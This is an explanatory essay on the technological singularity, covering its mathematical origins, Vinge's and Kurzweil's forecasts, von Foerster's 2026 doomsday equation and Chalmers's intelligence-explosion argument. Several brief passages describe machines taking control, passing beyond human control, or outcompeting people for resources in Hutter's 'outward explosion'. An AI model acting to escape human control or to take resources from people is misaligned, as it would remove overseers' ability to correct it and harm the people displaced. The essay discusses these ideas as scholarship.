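# The technological singularity as a social and existential event

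## What is the technological singularity, and in what sense is it a social event?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, ends human affairs as we know them. Most versions involve superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Many also include an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines repeatedly design more intelligent machines. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. Philosophers and social scientists took it up later, and by 2026 the heads of AI companies were using the word in interviews.

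Accounts of the singularity differ on its cause, its date, and whether the change would take hours or decades. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, concluded that the careful accounts still share three elements: acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. The discontinuity makes the singularity a social event, since machines could become very intelligent very quickly without a break in anyone's way of life. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson holds roughly that view, accepting the acceleration and the superintelligence but denying that this step matters more than earlier leaps in complexity.

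### The borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined or finite value. Take f(t) = 1/(T − t), where t is time and T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, the value grows without limit, and at T the formula divides by zero. Growth of this kind, which reaches infinity at a finite date, is called hyperbolic. Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time left before T.

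Unlike hyperbolic growth, exponential growth stays finite on every date, and each doubling takes the same time. Toby Walsh's first quibble in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) is that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, because many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. The quibble has some force, since an exponential curve contains no special date, and the "knee" that people see in it moves when they rescale the axes. Some authors do use hyperbolic curves, starting with the equation that Heinz von Foerster fitted to world population in 1960. But no real population or economy can be infinite, so the formula must stop applying by the date on which it gives an infinite value.

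The physical meaning of "singularity" comes from black holes. *Introducing the black hole* (Ruffini and Wheeler, 1971) describes an observer who follows collapsing matter inward. The matter is crushed to indefinitely high density, and tidal forces eventually tear the observer apart. Before that, the observer crosses a surface called the horizon, after which no force can prevent this end, though it is still a finite time away. People outside receive no light from within the horizon. At the centre, the usual physical quantities stop making sense. Writers on technology borrow both the centre and the horizon, often without saying which they mean.

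Ruffini and Wheeler stressed that how a black hole looks also depends on where the observer chooses to be. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter applied this idea to the technological singularity, discussing the views from outside and inside separately.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" for human history comes from a conversation recalled in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. They discussed how accelerating technology and changes in "the mode of human life" seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their present form. Ulam does not mention thinking machines in this sentence, although von Neumann was a pioneer of computing. Directly before it, he describes von Neumann's worry about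 values, a fear that civilisation might cease to prize abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future".

"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, and von Neumann and Ulam both knew it. It names the worst-behaved kind of isolated singular point, near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. A page later Ulam remarked that von Neumann's immense knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", the method by which mathematicians extend a function beyond the region where they first defined it. The method cannot carry a function into an essential singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, but together they suggest a point at which extrapolation from history fails. Eden traces the modern word to black holes and not to mathematics, which fits the later authors better than it fits this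 one. (Ulam also recorded that von Neumann thought a calamity soon after the Second World War extremely likely, and was wrong.)

In 1951, Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers and at some stage to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1959 and gave the idea its standard form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough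 to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good opened that essay with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He saw the machine primarily as a way to save humanity. He thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His guess that the first one would use vast artificial neural circuitry was better.

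Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his writings, he calls a short opinion piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983 his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". There he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and said the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. Klainerman (2026) quotes the passage in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*.

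Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set out the idea in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium. He defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "awake", large networks that awake together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Based on the steady growth of computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also quoted Ulam's sentence, but thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

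That correction shifted the idea's focus from human affairs to machines, though Vinge's essay was full of social detail. He expected that, as the event approached, automation would replace higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite. Radical ideas would become commonplace in months instead of decades. He wrote that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel the event approaching, because they met "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate honestly.

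Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave the idea its largest audience and its most confident dates. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each technology grows exponentially and then levels off in an S-curve, but the next builds on it and climbs more steeply, so the whole chain keeps growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, show how far Kurzweil stretched this law in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through brains and tools, to a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, and then onward until intelligence saturates the universe. He keeps the timetable in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to Sarosiek's review of that book, *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (2025), Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He envisions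 a merger with machines that gives people unlimited memory and wider perception, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine leaves people behind.

People were predicting when the break would come before computers existed. Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". Adams later applied the law to thought and expected its curve to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

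### Three claims under one name

These texts mix three claims that need different evidence. In a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky separated the claims and gave each a modest and a strong form.

| Claim | Modest form | Strong form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely |
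| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve on human intelligence can use the gain to improve further | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, and progress runs up to physical limits |
| Prediction horizon | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than gadgets would | Nobody can foresee what such minds will do without being as smart as they are |

Yudkowsky argued that the modest forms support one another, while the strong forms tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that the new minds won't change the pace or predictability of events. Kurzweil does this when he extends his curve as far as intelligence spreading into the cosmos. Vinge's use of the same trend is easier to defend because he extrapolates only up to the singularity, where he places the horizon.

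The horizon is the part of the idea that most deserves the name "singularity", and also the easiest to overstate. In a remark reproduced on an Elon University page about his work, Vinge said he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He argues by analogy. Humans solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run trial scenarios in their heads. Minds that ran such scenarios much faster still would differ from humans as humans differ from the lower animals.

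Yet Vinge's 1993 essay also describes what lies beyond the singularity. He expected minds there to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech, and to copy, merge and resize parts of themselves. So he did not consistently hold the strong view that nothing beyond the singularity can be predicted, and he did not need to. A weak chess player who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win. A workable definition of the prediction horizon is the point beyond which people cannot foresee events in enough detail to plan a life or a policy, because minds greater than theirs shape those events.

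Fisher and Severini find another mechanism, a social one, in Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge argued that each advance in automation brings such great economic, military and even artistic advantages that banning it merely ensures that someone else achieves it first. On this account, society helps cause the singularity and is also transformed by it. Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can rests on this argument, which he supports with a general appeal to human competitiveness. David Chalmers later restated Good's argument with explicit premises, but a premise about rivalry between states and firms needs historical evidence, which an analysis of intelligence does not provide.

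### What "existential" means here

People call the singularity existential in two senses. The first is the risk of human extinction, which hundreds of AI researchers ranked with pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement they signed in 2023. The second concerns the meaning and shape of human life: what people would do, what they would value and how they would see themselves. The title of an essay by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman refers to both, first to death and then to obsolescence. Klainerman reports that mathematicians fear an "existential threat" to their profession, which is existential in the second sense because it could come true without anyone dying.

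The two senses are easy to confuse. Klainerman traces the extinction warning to Vinge's 1983 piece, but the passage he quotes describes a world beyond human understanding and doesn't mention human deaths. In 1993 Vinge did list physical extinction among the possible outcomes, and added that it might not be the scariest. He imagined human-equivalent minds serving as components in larger ones, some used only for signal processing. Even the most benign outcome troubled him, because the singularity "contradicts some of our most deeply held notions of being".

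Within the second sense, meaning in life, which makes one person's life significant or worthwhile, must be distinguished from a purpose for the species. Kurzweil mostly writes about the purpose of the species. Fisher and Severini quote him calling the spread of order through the universe the "purpose" of technological change, and the singularity our "destiny". Sarosiek's objection to him concerns individual lives. She argues that awareness of death gives experience its value, and that Kurzweil never asks what would remain of that value if technology abolished death. Neither point answers the other, because humanity might fulfill a cosmic role while most people found their lives empty, and people have lived full lives without believing that the species has a purpose.

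### Breaks in society

If the break in human affairs is what matters, a machine need not be the thing that breaks. Several authors have moved the singularity into society itself, and they use "social singularity" or close variants of it in four ways:

- Max Borders, an American writer, means a society that its own networks reorganise, as decentralised cooperation takes over from hierarchy.
- Utiuzh and colleagues mean a condition in which society produces meanings that nobody can predict.
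- Jedlička means a break that the expectation of a technological singularity causes, whether or not the singularity ever comes.
- Andrey Korotayev and Alexander Panov, who study long-run historical trends, mean a turning point in world history at which a very old pattern of acceleration runs out.

Only Jedlička's version depends on people's beliefs about superintelligence, and none of the four versions requires that a superintelligence exist. Evidence for one version therefore gives little support to the others or to Good's intelligence explosion.

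### An event without an agreed test

Within five months, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described the singularity as both already here and still to come. On the podcast *Relentless*, released on July 25, 2026, he said "We're now, like, in the singularity", and that people were living in the moment they used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). On the a16z podcast, released on December 6, he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Newsweek, 2026). An edited Chinese transcript from the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网, *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西*, 2026) prints his sentence in English, "We are on the eve of the singularity", and also shows a host speaking of the singularity as already here.

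Altman had used the physical metaphor before. Klainerman recalls that he wrote in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." That order matches the physics, since anything falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity. But in no version of the metaphor can the eve of the singularity come after its arrival.

The reports do not show that Altman changed his mind about any fact. The journalists supplied their own definitions of the singularity, and these differed. ABC News described a threshold at which AI can improve itself, while Sanders described a turning point at which AI passes beyond human control and comprehension. AI could meet the first definition without meeting the second. Altman's December remarks are compatible with that reading, since he spoke of "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement without human input) as a button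 nobody had yet pushed. Sanders adds that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

Each of the three claims suggests a measurement, but each measurement has a problem. One could measure acceleration by tracking doubling times, but Eden's survey finds writers tracking computing power per dollar, economic output and the density of energy flows, which need not speed up together. One could test for an explosion by checking whether each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, but nobody has fixed a unit for improvements. If there is a prediction horizon, informed forecasts should fail at shorter and shorter range, but forecasts also fail because forecasters are bad. Von Neumann's version is the hardest to measure because it depends on which human affairs a person thinks matter.

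Vinge wrote that if the singularity never came, hardware performance would level off, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would live in a golden age that was also the end of progress. If it was approaching, increasingly high-level jobs would be automated and ideas would spread ever faster. When it arrived, it might seem as if all human artefacts had suddenly woken, provided networks were widespread enough. He set no threshold for any of these signs, and he warned that the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved.

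In December Altman called for limits that would delay the point beyond which people cannot predict the future. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he wants AI laboratories to agree on limits to how fast AI may improve itself. According to Sanders, he also wants governments to cap how far AI may exceed people in intelligence, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He did not expect the cap to be permanent, because he thinks people will get smarter too.

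## Does the long record of history point to a singularity?

Some people see the singularity as a pattern in world history with no special connection to machine intelligence. They hold that change has been speeding up for thousands of years, or for billions if biological evolution counts, along a curve that reaches infinity in the 2020s. That date can be calculated without considering AI, as three members of the University of Illinois electrical engineering department did in 1960, using estimates of world population since the time of Christ.

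### How growth can reach infinity

Bacteria in a warm dish with unlimited food each divide at the same average rate, no matter how many there are. If N is their number and a is the growth rate per bacterium, then dN/dt = aN, and the solution is exponential: N = N₀e^(at). The number doubles every 0.69/a units of time.

Now suppose that growth per head rises in step with numbers, so that when there are twice as many people, each of them also adds to the population twice as fast. Total growth then depends on the square of the number:

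dN/dt = aN²

Divide both sides by N². The left side becomes (1/N²)(dN/dt), which is the rate at which 1/N falls. So 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year, and a quantity that falls steadily reaches zero on a definite date. Call that date t₀. Then 1/N = a(t₀ − t), which is the same as

N = C/(t₀ − t), where C = 1/a.

N becomes infinite when 1/N reaches zero. This does not require an exponent of exactly 2. If dN/dt = aN^p, N reaches infinity at a finite date for any p above 1, grows exponentially when p = 1, and grows more slowly when p is below 1.

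Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, and fruit flies in milk bottles do level off along an S-curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that this might not hold for creatures that communicate. People form coalitions, and they imagined these merging until the whole species plays as one person in a game against nature. A bigger coalition copes better with hazards and lives better, so growth per head should rise with numbers. They let growth per head vary as N to the power 1/k, where k = 1 would give the square law, and estimated k from the data.

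### Friday, 13 November 2026

The data were 24 published estimates of world population, spread over about a hundred generations. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical deviation of about 7 percent. The value of k came out at 0.990, give or take 0.009, which is very close to the pure square law. The date had an error of 5.5 years either way, so it could have fallen anywhere from spring 2021 to spring 2032. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The arithmetic allowed the joke: 0.87 of the way through 2026 is mid-November, and a hundredth of a year is nearly four days.

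In 1960, 66.87 years remained. That number raised to the power 0.99 is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.8 billion. The same calculation for later years gives the following figures.

| Year | Years left | Formula | Actual population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
| 1974 | 52.87 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion |
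| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion |

The formula looked accurate for three decades, partly by luck. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) dates the end of hyperbolic growth to the early 1970s, but the real population was then above the curve, by half a billion in 1974, and the curve took some twenty years to catch up. It did so in the mid-1990s, which fits the view of the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also quotes, that the formula began to falter around 1993. The curve then rose far above the real population. About 8.3 billion people are alive now, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), but the formula gives about 33 billion, even with the latest date in the error band and the other constants unchanged.

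Population growth left the hyperbolic curve because people had fewer children. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now, and that the birth rate has halved from 32 to 16 per thousand people a year. The population took 121 years to grow from one billion to two, and 48 years to grow from two to four. On a hyperbola, the next doubling would have taken about half as long, roughly 24 years, but it took another 48. Hart expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion late this century.

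Von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for something like this. The last part of their paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculates that it would have to halve the birth rate, to just over two children per family. Cohen complains that von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing smaller families. That is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, in which he and his colleagues wrote that man "can take control over his fate in this matter". They did misjudge the difficulty, expecting such control to be extraordinarily hard to establish and to get harder every year, whereas birth rates fell without any worldwide mechanism to set them.

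Time's report on the paper, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, already said that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with him, agrees. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) says von Foerster wanted to show that forecasting with a model whose rules never change is hopeless, and to get humanity to limit population growth before finite resources did. I see no conflict between these aims and the paper's serious curve-fitting.

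 The better the formula fits two thousand years of data, the more clearly its absurd ending shows that the pattern has to change.

When the day came, most writers treated it as a curiosity. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, collected about 280 dated predictions of doomsday and concluded that such dates are poor guides to the future but great records of the fears of their time. In 1960 people feared overcrowding, and DeGeurin notes that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates. The failed prediction also matters for the technological singularity, because population is the hyperbolic trend with the best data, and its growth stopped being hyperbolic about half a century before the predicted date.

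### The same curve in lists of turning points

The "Countdown to Singularity" charts in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* plot how long ago each major milestone of evolution and history happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil called the pattern exponential. Korotayev points out that a straight line on such a chart means a power law, in this case a hyperbola, so Kurzweil had plotted a curve with a true mathematical singularity without realizing it.

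To find its date, Korotayev turned each wait upside down, as the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had done in 2003. A wait of a hundred years becomes a rate of 0.01 turning points a year. Korotayev then looked for the hyperbola that came closest to the points. For one of Kurzweil's lists, which Theodore Modis had compiled, the result was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

and the fit was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.999 (1 would mean that every point lay on the curve). Panov's own list gave nearly the same formula, with 1.9 on top and a date of 2027. By either formula the wait for the next turning point is about half the time left. That means one turning point per thousand years around the time of Christ, and one per century around 1830.

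Modis lists 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. Panov lists 19 "biospheric revolutions" after the origin of life, counting the collapse of the Communist bloc, which he added in a Russian version. Their entries for the last twelve thousand years follow.

| Modis, used by Kurzweil | Panov |
| --- | --- |
| Agriculture, c. 9000 BC | Neolithic revolution, 10,000–7000 BC |
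| Wheel, writing, large civilisations, c. 2900 BC | Cities and states, 4000–3000 BC |
| Greek democracy, Buddha, c. 440 BC | Empires, iron, new kinds of thinker, 800–500 BC |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome, c. 560 | Start of the Middle Ages, 400–630 |
| Renaissance, printing, New World, c. 1460 | Manufacture and printing, 1450–1550 |
| Industrial and political revolutions, c. 1775 | Steam and electricity, 1830–1840 |
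| Modern physics, radio, cars, aircraft, c. 1900 | (no entry) |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy, Sputnik, c. 1950 | Information revolution, 1950 |
| Internet, human genome, c. 1995 | Collapse of the Communist bloc, 1991 |

Korotayev had serious doubts about both lists, and he still has "lots of complaints" about which events they include and how they date them. He changed his mind because both lists give the same curve. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other's list, and they shared no sources. Their choices of events barely match for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev argues that two such different lists would hardly give the same curve unless evolution really followed it.

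### Who picks the events

There is a simpler explanation for the agreement. Suppose someone picks landmarks that are each about half as long ago as the one before. The wait after each landmark is then about half the time from that landmark to the present, so the rate is about 2 divided by that time. This is Korotayev's formula, and it holds whatever the landmarks are. Modis's early entries roughly follow this spacing, at 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion, 430 million and 210 million years ago. If two people disagree about the events and still get the same curve, the curve may come from how people space their examples.

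People who list history's major events place recent ones closer together because records and memories of recent times are richer, and people divide what they know well into finer pieces. Modis's entry for 430 million years ago covers the Cambrian explosion and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, a stretch of more than 200 million years, while the car and the transistor get separate entries fifty years apart. *Global Society as Singularity and Point* makes the general objection that events are "only our concepts of changes", so the appearance of *Homo sapiens* is one event on the scale of Big History (the study of the past from the Big Bang onwards) and a long process on the scale of hominid evolution.

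The lists also agree most on recent millennia, for which both authors follow the periods of any world history textbook. The last few entries fix the date of the singularity, because moving it by thirty years makes no visible difference to a point four billion years back. Panov's last gap runs from 1950 to 1991. Each gap is about half the time left until the singularity at its start, so this one points to the 2020s. If he had ended it in 1969, with the first message on the ARPANET, the internet's ancestor, it would have pointed to the mid-1980s. Ending it in 2012, with the breakthrough in deep learning, would have pointed to the 2060s. The other entries would reduce the effect on the overall fit, but the choice of method also moves the date. Panov's own calculation gave 2004, and Sergey Grinchenko, working from another list, got 1981.

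The formula for Kurzweil's list can be tested. After the last milestone, in 1995, it implies others in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each on a par with the Industrial Revolution, and infinitely many more by 2029. A reader could count deep learning as the 2012 milestone and the pandemic as the 2020 one, but without a rule for which events are too small to count, almost any decade would pass the test.

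Korotayev has a better argument for the part of the curve that covers the human era, and I would give it weight. He cites Alexey Fomin, who calculated that the human population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one turning point and the next, and that the intervals shrank by about the same factor. We would expect this if more people meant more inventors, and if each major invention let the population grow. The rate of turning points would then rise in proportion to population and follow the same kind of hyperbolic curve.

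 It offers no reason why bacteria and dinosaurs, which invented nothing, should lie on the same curve and share its end date.

Tracking a measured quantity would avoid having to choose events. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014) uses the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second. For human societies this amounts to energy use per person: about 4,000 kilocalories a day for hunter-gatherers, 12,000 for early farmers, 35,000 for people in industrial societies two centuries ago, and 55,000 for the average person today. Chaisson describes the recent rise as exponential, so there is no date at which it would become infinite, and he doubts that anyone can predict evolutionary events accurately, even in principle.

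Even a hyperbola that fits good data is weak evidence of what happens at its end. Von Foerster and colleagues ran their formula backwards and found that the population would have been one person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. People concluded that the formula did not apply that far back. The infinite population it predicts at the other end calls for the same conclusion, which leaves open whether growth will level off, collapse or continue by some other rule.

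### A change of trend or a crisis of meaning

Korotayev draws the same conclusion, although he accepts the curve. He sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by orders of magnitude around 2029. Population growth began to slow a few decades before its singular date, and he thinks the overall pace of evolution has done so too. He interprets the singularity as an inflection point, where a very old acceleration gives way to a long slowdown. Vinge, by contrast, had described a levelling-off as the world in which the singularity never comes.

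This would still be a break in human affairs. For several centuries people have been able to assume that their children's world would change faster than their own, and they have built careers, investments and political hopes on it. If Korotayev is right, that acceleration was limited to one period. His evidence is much stronger for population than for technology, where he relies on studies of slowing growth that date from 2018 or earlier, before the recent acceleration of AI research.

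In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), the Russian historian and psychologist Akop Nazaretyan predicts a "polyfurcation" around the middle of the century, a point at which history could branch in several directions. He bases the date on calculations that he says Australian, Russian and American researchers made independently. Korotayev objects that the Australian, Graeme Snooks, never calculated a singularity, that Kurzweil never extrapolated a hyperbola, and that Panov's result was 2004. Without those calculations, the mid-century date has little support.

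Nazaretyan's account of the crisis does not depend on the date. He argued that the more destructive a society's technology becomes, the stronger the cultural restraints it needs to survive. Those restraints have long come from shared meanings such as religion, nation and class, but these often unite people against an enemy. Once small groups can do enormous damage, that kind of solidarity becomes dangerous to everyone. Societies then need to develop, in time, new shared meanings that can unite people without an enemy. Panov's *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* (2015) likewise treats the singularity as a system crisis that a civilisation may or may not overcome.

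The historical evidence for Nazaretyan's rule is hard to judge, because societies that failed to restrain themselves may have left few records, and those that survived will seem to confirm it. But his worry is plausible even if history follows no such law. Nuclear weapons already require restraint among people who share few beliefs, and wider access to destructive technology would make this harder.

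### The cancelled singularity

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, interpreted the broken curve differently in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). He treated the hyperbola as the real product of a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history more output allowed more people to live. Each turn of the loop made the next one faster. Around the 1960s, families stopped having more children as they grew richer. Output kept growing, but it no longer produced inventors at an increasing rate, so growth stopped accelerating toward a singularity.

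AI could restore the missing link between wealth and research. If a company can buy computers that do the work of researchers, it can turn money into research without the decades it takes to raise and educate a child. The research produces better technology, which produces more money to buy more computers. On this view, a singularity caused by AI would be a return to a very old trend, which makes it less strange than it seems when compared only with the steady growth of the past sixty years.

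This mechanism explains both the fit and the failure, but it does not show that the loop will run away a second time. If N in the equation dN/dt = aN^p now stands for the number of human and artificial researchers, growth runs away only if p is above 1. More researchers make more discoveries, but if each discovery leaves harder problems behind, p could fall below 1 and growth would slow. Two thousand years of population estimates give a value of p close to 2, but they describe people who lived mostly by farming and can't be used to estimate p for machines.

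In the old loop, growth produced more people, some of whom became inventors. In Alexander's restored version, the additional researchers are machines, so the economy could accelerate while the human population shrank.

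## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion hold?

Alexander's restored loop runs away only if machine research speeds up further machine research enough. Good assumed in 1965 that it would. The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's remark into an argument with numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used three labels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, and each step holds only in the absence of what Chalmers calls defeaters:

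1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a far more cautious timeline than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

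A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest would each be one. The limits that Altman called for in December 2026 would count for as long as they lasted. If machines try to build better machines and can't, that makes a premise false rather than being a defeater. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational: people might decide against AI+, or AI+ might see no advantage in creating its own successors. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

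### The three premises

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that if the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether the machines would be conscious.

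The second premise holds only if people build the first AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, since parents cannot easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Brain simulation may not be either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading AI systems all come from machine learning, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010, when Chalmers could not know which method would succeed.

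The third premise is based on Good's idea. The first machine to surpass its human designers builds a more intelligent machine, which builds another, and so on, each more intelligent than its builder by at least the same ratio. If nothing interrupts this process, the machines eventually surpass every level of intelligence, including AI++. This requires every increase in intelligence to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this requirement the proportionality thesis and says it is the most promising place to attack his argument.

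Some people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can be measured in both humans and machines. Chalmers therefore offers a version of the argument that does not assume it is. If an ability, such as programming, helps its owner create systems with more of that ability, it could explode by itself. Other abilities would explode with it only if they were correlated with it. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. An explosion in programming ability might therefore transform scientific research without increasing wisdom.

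### Constant, growing and shrinking gains

Suppose the best human designers have an ability of 100 and the first machine to beat them reaches 110. Suppose also that AI++ requires an ability of 10,000, which is a hundred times the human level, a multiple Chalmers uses as an example. Progress from there depends on how each generation's percentage gain compares with the one before.

| Gain per generation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 7th | Reaches 10,000 |
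| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant: 10%, 10%, 10%… | 110 | 121 | 133 | 161 | 195 | 49th generation |
| Doubling: 10%, 20%, 40%… | 110 | 132 | 185 | 865 | 26,880 | 7th generation |
| Halving: 10%, 5%, 2.5%… | 110 | 116 | 118 | 121 | 121 | never |

In the halving case, every machine is better than its builder and the chain never ends, yet no machine exceeds about 121.4. If the gains shrink more slowly, the machines can eventually pass any level, but this may take too many generations to be useful in practice. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation number), reaching 10,000 takes about 60 billion billion generations.

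The table leaves out time. If each generation takes a year, constant gains need 49 years to reach AI++, which is too slow to call an explosion. Chalmers gets a faster result by also assuming that each machine runs twice as fast as its builder. The first generation then takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. But by the 49th generation the machines would have to run about 560 trillion times as fast as the first designer. Chalmers accepts that the infinite version is physically impossible, but argues that speed and intelligence could still go far beyond human levels before reaching a limit.

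### Where one stands

Extra speed may not look like extra intelligence to anybody. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world. Doubling the speed of the computer that runs it all would speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, so they would notice no change unless they could see our world, which would seem to slow down. If the speed-up were hyperbolic, they would live through an endless future in a finite stretch of our time, and our world would seem to them to stop.

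People outside the virtual world would notice the beginning. For a while they could record events there and replay them in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Later they could measure only its heat and some coarse statistics. Efficient minds would compress their information, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. Hutter doubts that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence. So a singularity could happen without its participants noticing, and outsiders would eventually be unable to follow it.

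The part of this result about insiders holds only when minds and their surroundings speed up together. AI systems in 2026 share a world with people, courts and chip factories, none of which speed up when a model does. A machine that speeds up while its surroundings stay slow has more time to think before each event, and it makes better decisions by the standards of those surroundings.

The half of Hutter's argument about outsiders is more relevant to society. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers. In an outward explosion, people would compete with the machines for resources and lose. This would ruin them even if they did not recognise the process as intelligent. Hutter also does not think people could keep up for long as outsiders by attaching computers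 to their brains. The artificial part would keep growing until the biological part became superfluous, and they would gradually turn into insiders.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

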